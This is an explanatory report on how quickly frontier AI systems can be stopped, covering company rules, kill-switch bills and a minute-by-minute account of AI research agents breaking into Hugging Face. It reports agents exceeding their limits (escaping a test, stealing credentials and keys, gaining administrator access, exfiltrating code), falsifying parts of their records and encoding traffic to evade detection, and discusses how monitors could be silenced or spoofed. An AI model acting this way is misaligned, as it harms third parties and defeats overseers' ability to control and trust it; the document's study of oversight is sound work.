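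Repeated false alarms do harm that no single calculation includes. Customers may stop relying on the service, and staff may start dismissing alerts without reading them, as staff at Knight Capital did with the emails. A team can partly correct for this by tracking how often each kind of alert proves true and using that record to estimate p.

A company that counts only its own losses will also wait too long to stop a system. Stopping mainly hurts the company and its customers, but in July much of the harm from not stopping fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision.

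### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now sets a deadline for the decision. Its monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish that an alert is false within 30 minutes of the page, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Paged responders may also end an experiment.

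The new rule requires staff to justify continuing, whereas before they had to justify stopping. On 19 July, responders began stopping the evaluation more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the new rule had been in force and the alert had paged staff immediately, they would have had to pause the evaluation about five hours earlier.

OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so up to an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone met both 30-minute targets. By comparison, Knight Capital's router did all its damage in 45 minutes.

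The rule also might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The port sweep was real, so the alert was not strictly false, and staff would have had to pause the run. But someone who had traced the sweep to a hacking test might have called the alert a false positive and closed the case. The rule would be firmer if OpenAI made clear that staff must show that the activity was permitted, not just explain where it came from.

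OpenAI describes the rule for training, evaluations and its staff's coding agents, where a pause doesn't cut off paying customers. Applying it to a public model would be much more disruptive, since an alert that took 40 minutes to disprove would interrupt the service for everyone. A company could use the same deadline for a public model if it paused only the affected accounts.

### Automatic triggers

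An automatic trigger removes decision time. OpenAI plans a tool that ends evaluations when staff do not respond, and its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, with milder responses to lesser problems. It has also automated some of the work that precedes a human decision. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of monitoring before the human response, the last of which is an automated investigation. If that investigation is reliable, staff should need less time to determine whether an alert is real.

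Operators have to weigh speed against false stops, which can be very common when real misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. That makes about 1,000 false alerts a day alongside nine true ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of alerts are true. One such alert may justify pausing a single session, which delays one user by a few minutes, but it would not justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

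Outsiders could also trigger a stop on purpose. Someone might hide text on a web page that makes visiting agents behave suspiciously, so that the monitor pauses each of them. If a certain number of alerts shut down the whole model, an attacker with enough accounts could cut off every customer. A person reviewing the alerts might notice that they all involved the same page. A developer could limit the danger by letting software pause individual sessions and accounts, but requiring a person's approval or evidence from several independent sources for anything broader.

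Requiring a person's approval does not remove the risk of outside influence. Amazon's warning on a Thursday led to two models being withdrawn by Friday night, although Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models. Nothing published suggests bad faith, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary that he was worried about all the most capable models, according to Herrera and Nolan. But a company that wanted to hurt a rival could give a similar warning. Because people made the decision, Anthropic at least had a chance to argue its case, which it would not have had with a purely automatic trigger.

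The monitored system may also be able to interfere with the trigger for stopping it. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with that access might be able to silence an alarm or raise a false one. Both an automatic stop and a person deciding whether to stop the system therefore need at least one source of evidence that the agents cannot access.

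OpenAI's monitor for long-running models combines the two kinds of trigger. It can pause a session by itself and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. People still take time to decide, but the agent is paused while they do, so a delay loses work rather than causing further harm. However, the user wants the work finished and may approve a restart too readily, much as Citigroup's trader overrode warnings in 2022. For severe alerts, somebody with no stake in the task could approve the restart instead.

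## Do laws or company commitments set a maximum stop time?

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule voluntarily and can change it at any time. The main laws and bills on stopping AI systems set no comparable time limit in numbers. They set deadlines in days for incident reports and appeals, but any requirements on how fast a system must be stopped use words such as "promptly" and "immediate".

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven. None of them fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. A stopping rule also needs to specify whether operators must have a way to stop the system, who may order them to use it, how soon it must take effect, whether anyone must test it beforehand, and what result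 counts as a stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will by then be in the House Democratic leadership.

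The U.S. House of Representatives text of 13 July gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring a shutdown capability. The rules would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test might exclude the newest models. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted against it in June, so it had earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not have required Anthropic to be able to stop it. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap then.

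The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and hiding from a monitoring system. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This last category is broad enough that the Secretary could order a stop before much damage had happened.

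Under the kill switch bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran, the government can act only after something has gone wrong. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) makes the power sound more preventive than it is in the bill's text, describing it as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no time limit for this, so the government's decision could be the longest part of the stop.

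Once the order arrives, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The bill sets no time limit for the stop itself, but a company cannot honestly confirm a stop that has not happened, so the phrase also works as a loose deadline for stopping. Even so, Anthropic could have argued that four and a half hours was as soon as practicable for a service with hundreds of millions of customers, and officials would have had few measured times to compare with that figure.

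The bill is much more exact about paperwork:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours |
| Secretary answers | 5 days |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days |
| Company corrects a minor violation or technical defect without penalty | 30 days after discovering it |

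The company couldn't keep a system running by asking for reconsideration, because the request does not suspend the order and fails if the Secretary doesn't answer in time.

The 30-day allowance for defects is more worrying. If an off switch fails during an emergency because of a software bug, the company could call the bug a technical defect, fix it within 30 days and argue that it never violated the law. A court might reject that argument after a serious accident, but the wording allows it.

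Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations. For violating the emergency provisions, they reach $20 million a day, an amount Knight Capital lost in about two minutes. Because the fines are set per day, a company that stopped its system after 50 minutes might face the same maximum as one that took 20 hours, even if officials thought both were too slow.

The bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown capability in advance. The government would verify a stop only after the company had confirmed it. Within 180 days, the department would publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could include drills and target times. But under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit, so the public might never learn how long a stop took.

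It is also doubtful that the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial test, as taking place in a controlled environment. A harder objection to answer is that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, and OpenAI did not offer its main research model to anyone.

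For the same reason, the bill probably would not cover a developer that only publishes weights for others to download. Lieu bases his case for acting quickly on closed models, arguing in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that "advanced closed-weight models" are already breaking into other companies.

Feldgoise and colleagues list two more congressional proposals for AI kill switches, S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean. Congress had enacted neither by late November.

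Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. This is a little unfair to Lieu's bill, which requires the technical capability and has officials check the result. But the bill doesn't specify the tests and times that would show whether the capability works. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that under current law, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to a runaway system at short notice, and that if its operator refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court.

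### California's definition of a full shutdown

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly" carry out a *full shutdown*. The bill defined this as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The definition does not cover copies that other people have downloaded, because the developer does not control them. It still requires more than withdrawing a model from customers. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 would not have qualified if the company was still running the model internally. OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 would have been complete on 29 July at the earliest, when staff found the last known checkpoint, nine days after they blocked the evaluation.

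Technology companies strongly opposed SB 1047. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, critics including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face objected to its "technically infeasible requirements". They were objecting to the bill in general, so the complaint does not show how hard the companies thought a full shutdown would be.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order instructed state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms by 16 November (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*), but placed no duty on developers.

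The recommendations, released two days after that date, would have the state set baseline safety standards, require developers to prepare "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The shutdown power would cover systems that officials deem dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

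The California plan comes closer to requiring a test than the federal bill does, because it uses the word "verified". The state also has a way to organise the verification, since Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. A verifier could time a developer stopping a model, but could also just read and approve the written procedure, which wouldn't show how long a stop takes. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a similar concern about both the state and federal proposals, which depend on officials recognising an emergency and on a shutdown procedure that may never have been tested.

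California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires a frontier developer to report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. Neither deadline requires the developer to stop the model in the meantime.

Federal law could still restrict what California does next. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another 2026 House bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A requirement for outside verification of shutdown procedures might well count as such an obligation. In November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in place.

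### The EU, China and Korea

The EU's AI Act is already law, but its rules for high-risk systems take effect later than the rest. High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, so the furniture wholesaler's restocking agent would almost certainly not be one. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

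A safe state differs from a full shutdown. A developer could end every copy of an agent and still leave a payment half made, while an agent that finished or reversed the payment before pausing might be safe with all its copies intact. In that case, the slower stop could be better. However, Perez notes that the requirement does not specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

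General-purpose models fall under other parts of the Act, including Article 93, which allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the EU's 2025 voluntary code of practice for these models, a provider may also have to withdraw or recall a model when its risk becomes unacceptable. The code gives providers between two and fifteen days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm, but sets no deadline for withdrawal.

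China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and to report it. The rule covers what a model produces, so it fits a chatbot better than an agent that is misusing a password. According to Perez, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization also mentions an "emergency shutdown".

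The instruments with the most detailed stopping provisions compare as follows:

| Instrument | Capability required | Who may order a stop | Deadline | Test in advance | What counts as stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes | Secretary of Homeland Security | Confirmation "as soon as practicable" | No | Undefined |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | The developer | "Promptly" | No timed test | The model and all derivatives the developer controls stop |
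| California's 2026 recommendations | Yes | State officials, in an emergency | "Immediate" | "Verified" protocols | Undefined |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system | None | No timed test | "A halt in a safe state" |

### What companies have promised

Developers' frontier safety policies deal mainly with whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy also covered models already in use. It said the company would replace a model with a less capable one if it could not control the risk by other means. The policy set no time limit for doing this, and Anthropic has since rewritten it.

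More recent promises are about the pace of development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez points out that slowing the development of new models does not settle how to stop one that is already running.

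OpenAI's 30-minute rule is still the closest thing to a maximum stop time, but it limits only decision time. Microsoft's 2022 standard covers execution time, but developers choose the figure, which is an estimate rather than a limit.

### Should the law set a number?

The best argument for a statutory deadline is that it makes violations clear, since a two-hour shutdown plainly breaks a one-hour limit, while nobody can say in advance whether it is "prompt". To prove compliance, a company would have to record when it received the order and when the system took its last action. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published such a record for its 2026 shutdown. Financial regulators have shown that a precise time limit is possible, at least for alerts, which EU rules require within five seconds.

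Governments will also impose deadlines in an emergency, whether or not the law sets one. According to Anthropic's source, the company learned of its 90-minute deadline in a phone call. During that dispute, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A deadline can shape how companies build their systems only if they know about it well in advance.

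AI systems differ too much for a single maximum stop time. Five minutes is far too long for an agent placing hundreds of orders a second, but may be too short for a hospital to switch to its fallback. Lawmakers could set separate limits for suspending one account and for withdrawing a whole model, but even withdrawing a model could mean very different things at two companies.

American workplace law addresses a similar problem with mechanical power presses, which stamp metal and can crush a hand. Where a light sensor protects the worker, the employer measures the press's stopping time and multiplies it by 63 inches a second, an assumed hand speed, to find how far the sensor must be from the danger. The required distance therefore varies with the press, and the rule does not set one stopping time for all of them. A press that stops in a quarter of a second needs about 16 inches, and one that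 takes half a second needs twice that.

An AI law could likewise let companies that take longer to stop their systems operate under tighter limits. Suppose the wholesaler can afford to lose $21,000 and needs 70 minutes to stop its agent. A spending cap of $300 a minute would keep its losses within that amount. A company with the same loss limit that could stop its agent in seven minutes could set the cap at $3,000 a minute. This approach works for financial losses but not for harms that nobody can measure by the minute.

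Companies can also game a fixed limit. Suppose a law had given the wholesaler ten minutes from the director's order to the stop. Its gateway refused requests within two seconds, so the company could have claimed to meet the limit while the fourth copy kept buying chairs. If the law counted every wrong purchase, the company would have had to cut its execution time from 25 minutes to ten, but this would have shortened the whole stop only from 70 minutes to 55. The director could also have met the limit more easily by waiting to give the order until the engineer had everything ready.

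Perez describes an accident that shows how little a limit on execution time can achieve if nobody triggers the stop promptly. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt tightened around his throat. The law required a marked stop button, which anybody could have pressed, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later, and a faster brake would have made no difference.

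Starting the deadline earlier also causes problems. A deadline that runs from the moment a company becomes aware of the harm gives a company with poor monitoring longer to act than one with good monitoring. If the deadline runs from the first harmful action instead, a company may break the law before anyone could reasonably have known about the harm. Separate limits for alerts, decisions and execution would avoid the worst of these problems, though staff under a strict decision limit might start closing doubtful alerts as false.

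The most serious objection to a mandated switch is that attackers could target it. Whoever controls it can cut off a service that hospitals and businesses depend on, and OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to systems they were not meant to reach. A company can protect the switch by requiring two people to approve its use. But if the second person takes ten minutes to reach at night, a five-minute deadline gives the company a reason to remove that protection. The deadline would also leave little time to check that a purported government order was genuine.

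These objections apply mostly to a single short deadline for every system, and much less to a duty to measure. Lawmakers choosing a number today would have very little evidence to use, because the public record of full withdrawals and shutdowns of frontier models covers only one evening at Anthropic in June and ten days at OpenAI in July. They could start by requiring each developer to time its own stops and report the results to a regulator, then set limits for particular kinds of stop once they know how fast a well-prepared company can carry them out.

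## How much time does a frontier deployment allow?

The American rule for mechanical presses uses a measured stopping time to set a safe distance. Chemical plants reverse this reasoning: the danger sets a time limit, and the stop must finish within it. For an AI system, that limit is the *time to irreversible harm*, the time a fault can run before it causes damage that stopping cannot undo.

### Stopping time as a design requirement

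The international standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a protective sensor and a dangerous machine part:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time needed to stop. Pilz's *Effectiveness of safeguards using safety distances* divides T into the sensor's reaction time and the machine's. C allows for how far somebody can reach without being detected, for example between two beams of a light curtain, a device that stops the machine when something interrupts its beams. For a curtain with three widely spaced beams, ManualsLib's *Calculation formula for safety distance S in accordance with EN 999* sets C at 850 millimetres, the length of an arm.

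The sensor manufacturer Dadisick works through an example with closely spaced beams, for which C is only 48 millimetres. The curtain reacts in 0.030 seconds, a monitoring unit takes another 0.025, and the machine needs 0.300 to stop, so T is 0.355 seconds. With an approach speed of 1,600 millimetres a second, almost exactly the 63 inches of the American rule, the distance is:

S = 1,600 × 0.355 + 48 = 616 mm

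If wear later lengthened the machine's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the required distance would rise to 936 millimetres, and a curtain at 616 millimetres would be too close to the machine. The formula therefore gives a safe distance only if T is measured accurately. The 2010 edition of the standard has an annex on measuring a machine's stopping performance, according to the contents list published by BSI, the British standards body.

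Chemical plants and refineries use a time instead of a distance. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines process safety time as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. For a tank that is filling up, the software company Cenosco counts from when the liquid reaches the level that triggers the safety system to when the tank overflows. It notes that the valve is usually the slowest part of the response, because large valves can take a long time to close. According to a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis (2025), the international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to state how quickly each safety function must bring the plant to a safe state within this time.

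A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this somewhat arbitrary and explains that the spare half allows for the response slowing as valves stick and sensors get dirty. This margin covers a response that slows by about 7 per cent a year for ten years. Equipment that hardly slows can safely have a smaller margin.

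The equivalent requirement for an AI system is:

detection time + decision time + execution time < time to irreversible harm

Dearden starts the clock when the safety system triggers, because nobody may be able to tell when the original fault began. AI operators have the same difficulty telling when the first harmful action occurred. If they start the clock at the alert instead, the total no longer includes detection time, but the time available also shrinks by however long the alert took to arrive.

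The comparison with machines has a weakness, which is that an agent's speed is harder to predict. Engineers know how fast a person's hands can move and can calculate how fast a tank fills, but an agent's speed depends on the model, the number of copies and the defences it meets, and a new model can change it suddenly. An agent may also find a shorter route to the harm than its operator expected.

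Safety researchers have begun to define control of AI in terms of time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI developer whose own staff use coding agents. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a developer with a working off switch could still lose control if it acted too slowly to prevent the harm.

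Carlucci and colleagues also could not determine from published information whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough given how fast agents act. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face provides some evidence.

### How fast the July intrusion moved

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published timelines to the minute. The table starts with the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data. Most of the times come from OpenAI, but those for administrator access and the last action come from Hugging Face's technical report, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

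| Time (UTC) | What had happened | Time since first disclosure | What could still undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A production machine discloses internal data, including credentials | 0 | Replacing the credentials |
| 11 July, 05:04 | The credentials are on the agents' shared message board | 26 minutes | Replacing the credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11 h 29 min | Rebuilding the machine |
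| 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines) | 18 h 5 min | Rebuilding the clusters and replacing every key they held |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents have downloaded private source code | 44 h 12 min | Nothing |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face has cut off access | 57 h 36 min | |

The 26 minutes were the time available for a narrow stop. Until 05:04, as far as the published record shows, only one agent had those credentials, so ending its run might have contained the leak. Once the credentials were on the board, any agent that read it could use them. A leaked credential is not irreversible harm in itself, because its owner can replace it, but only after learning of the leak.

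The next stage took longer. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face puts the first broad administrator access at 22:43, which is 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's also covers control of the underlying machines, which the agents gained in more clusters early the next morning.

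None of this had yet done lasting damage to Hugging Face's systems, partly because the agents were looking for something else. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It sent every destructive command to the company's cloud provider as a request for a simulation. An agent trying to destroy data could have started as soon as it had access. To prevent that kind of harm, a halt would have had to come by about 22:43 on 11 July, more than a day before the source code left.

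The estimate therefore depends on the harm and the starting point, but it is a matter of hours. The chemical engineers' margin of half, applied to the time from the first command, would have required a stop to take less than 3 hours and 18 minutes. Anthropic's decision in June may alone have taken slightly longer than that, and in July OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert to start a shutdown.

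One incident is weak evidence for a general limit. The agents ran with safeguards off, which probably made them faster than customers' agents would be. According to noze, a configuration error had also given the shared service whose credential they used at 22:43 far more rights than it needed. A company without that error would have had more time, so operators cannot estimate the time to irreversible harm from the model alone.

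Hugging Face's own stop was too slow by any of these measures. The agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Most of that time fell on a weekend. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts were not given enough priority and nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert now pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

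### How many actions fit into a delay?

Another way to judge a delay is to count what the agents could do during it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* puts the total at 17,613 recovered actions, beginning at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The last was at 14:14 on 13 July, so the campaign lasted 107 hours and 46 minutes:

17,613 ÷ 107.8 hours ≈ 163 actions an hour

At that rate, about 82 actions fit into the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. About 570 fit into 3 hours and 29 minutes, the longest Anthropic's decision in June could have taken.

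The average hides large differences between days, which noze's daily counts make clear:

| Period | Actions an hour | In 30 minutes | In 3 h 29 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign | 163 | 82 | 569 |
| 10 July, the quietest full day | 47 | 24 | 165 |
| 11 July, the busiest day | 320 | 160 | 1,114 |

The agents took 44 per cent of all their actions on the busiest day, when they got into Hugging Face's production systems. This is probably typical of intrusions: attackers search slowly for a way in and then speed up once they find one. An operator who planned around the average would have underestimated that day's pace by half. The daily figures are also averages, so the busiest half-hour must have had well over 160 actions.

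The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune. The *Plain English* article reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access its credential and key stores, but the agents still read one file that contained 136 keys. A delay that allowed only that file to be read would have been worse than one that allowed all 84 blocked attempts.

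Many agents shared the work, so no single one had to be fast. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents were taking part by the afternoon of 11 July. If they had split that day's 7,677 recovered actions equally, each would have carried out about 11. The true number per agent was higher, because Hugging Face could not see what the agents did elsewhere. Even so, an alarm set to catch one unusually busy agent might have missed all of them.

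### Would an earlier alert have been enough?

OpenAI addresses the problem of speed through earlier detection. It says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. Even if staff had needed the same 5 hours and 34 minutes as on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the evaluation at least 18 hours before the first disclosure.

This claim should be treated with caution because OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely, and it is easier to build a monitor that catches a known attack than one that catches the next. The monitor also relies on records of what the agents thought and did, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read, which would remove the problem if it holds for future models. Even when the monitor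 pages someone, the system may not be halted, as the decision of 27 June to let the evaluation run showed.

The idea is still a good one, and machine designers use a similar one. They often cannot make a press stop faster, so they move the light curtain further out. Agents in the rebuilt test environment first reached the open internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 76.5 hours before the first disclosure at Hugging Face. A rule that ended every run at that point would have given staff more than three days to find and stop the others. The *Plain English* article recommends such a rule, even when the agent's behaviour looks scientifically interesting.

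An early trigger produces more false stops, just as a light curtain placed too far from a press stops it whenever somebody walks past. In a test environment that is supposed to have no internet access, false stops should be rare, because an agent that reaches the internet is by definition doing something its operators did not allow. It is much harder to define such a trigger for a customer's agent that needs the internet to do its job.

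### Faster and slower harms

An intrusion that takes hours falls somewhere in the middle of the range. Deleting a database can take seconds, which is too fast for any realistic stop, so the damage depends on whether somebody can restore the data. A company that makes a backup every night and keeps it where the agent cannot reach it loses at most a day's records. Without a backup, the first command is irreversible, and the only useful control is one that blocks it before it runs.

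Stealing a model's weights takes longer because the file is so big:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ speed of the connection

If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, copying them over a connection that carries 1 billion bits a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. A partial copy is of little use to a thief, so an operator who cuts the connection after two hours still prevents most of the harm. If outbound traffic were limited to 10 million bits a second, the same theft would take more than nine days. Carlucci and colleagues list such limits among the controls that developers plausibly have.

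A limit on outbound traffic does little to protect smaller secrets. One private file that the agents took in July was 731 megabytes and would pass through the slower connection in under ten minutes. A password would take no noticeable time. Thieves can also use several connections at once, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic.

Bad advice from a chatbot has no single deadline, unlike the theft of weights, where stopping a minute after the copy is complete achieves almost nothing. Suppose a faulty update makes a model give dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 health conversations, and it has ten million of these a day. The advice would reach 1,000 people a day, or about 42 an hour. Some act on it at once, others wait or ask a doctor, and the company may be able to warn the rest. Each hour of delay adds about the same amount of harm, so stopping late is still well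 worth doing.

| Harm | Time before it becomes irreversible | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database, no backup | Seconds | Refusing the command |
| Leaked credential | Until somebody uses it | Replacing it quickly |
| Intrusion like July's | Roughly 6 to 18 hours to broad administrator access | An earlier alert |
| Theft of a terabyte of weights | About 2 hours to 9 days, depending on the connection | Limiting outbound traffic |
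| Dangerous advice | Different for each user | Limiting how many people receive it |

### What buys time

An operator who cannot stop a system fast enough can try to slow the harm. The simplest way is a *rate limit*, such as a cap on the wholesaler's spending per minute. A limit on each agent would have done little to slow the agents in July. If each of 700 agents had been allowed ten actions an hour, the group could still have carried out 7,000 an hour, more than 20 times its recorded pace on the busiest day. An effective limit would have had to cover the whole group, and OpenAI's security leaders did not know that the agents were working together.

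Operators can also delay risky actions. If the wholesaler had held every order for 90 minutes, the first wrong order would have been due to leave at 15:30. The agents placed their last one by 15:10, so the engineer would have had 20 minutes to cancel them all. To keep a margin of half, the hold would need to be 140 minutes, twice the 70 minutes the stop took. A warehouse can usually wait that long for chairs. The alert would need to count queued orders, though, because one that counted only sent orders would not go off until the hold had ended.

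Some actions cannot wait two hours but can wait for somebody to approve them. Human approval works only if people have few actions to review. At 30 seconds each, checking all 17,613 actions in July would have taken one person 147 hours, longer than the whole campaign lasted. Tired reviewers also tend to approve whatever they are shown.

Software can do most of this checking. In OpenAI's coding product for customers, a second model can review any action that needs extra permission and block it or ask the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the agents' sessions from July, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results are preliminary, and the reviewer was off during the tests in which the incident took place. People took days to notice the intrusion, but if the results hold up, the reviewer would have interrupted it with a check that takes seconds.

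Short-lived credentials give an intruder less time to use what it has stolen. A five-minute token disclosed at 04:38 would have expired 21 minutes before the credentials appeared on the shared board. But the tokens that agents had obtained for OpenAI's software repository on 9 July were valid for a year. Short lifetimes help much less if the intruder can make new credentials. The agents could do this in July because they stole signing keys from both companies, so the companies had to replace the keys as well as the tokens.

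Staged release, which CrowdStrike promised after its 2024 outage, also allows more time to halt a model. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, releasing a model to 1 per cent of them for a day does as much damage as releasing it to everyone for 14.4 minutes, so the stop time can be 100 times as long. Staged release is less effective against rare faults. If a dangerous failure occurs once in ten million conversations and the first stage has a million, the fault will most likely go unnoticed until the wider release.

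Staging would also have been useful inside OpenAI. After the repairs in early July, the company started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, and further batches on 10 and 11 July brought many new participants to the message board. If OpenAI had started with a small batch and examined its behaviour before launching the next, it would have had a better chance of finding the board while few agents were using it. This would have delayed the research by perhaps a day or two. The *Plain English* article argues that a test able to cause an incident at another organisation needs the same security as a live product, though developers may see less need for caution in a test than in a public release.

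All these measures need regular review, for the reason Dearden gives for valves. A stop tends to get slower as a company adds copies, access routes and suppliers, and the time available shrinks as models improve. If a later model needed half the time that July's agents took to get from the first command to administrator access, keeping half of that time as a margin would leave 1 hour and 39 minutes for the stop.

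### What no stop can reach

The developer cannot control copies of weights that have been published or stolen. It can cancel a thief's access to its systems, but the thief can keep running the copy on their own machines.

Hugging Face found this useful in July. When its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, though it would usually have taken days. Because users can run the model on their own machines, no provider could have withdrawn it during the analysis or could stop an attacker from using it.

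During the attack, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it or whether the weights were public, so it had no developer to call. It cut off the agents' access to its own systems, which would have worked equally well whether the model was hosted, published or stolen. For copies that nobody controls, the relevant stop time is how long the victim takes to cut off their access.

Cutting off access also requires knowing which secrets the intruder has. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. A company that replaced only the secrets it found this way would have left the other three quarters usable and might have believed the incident was over.

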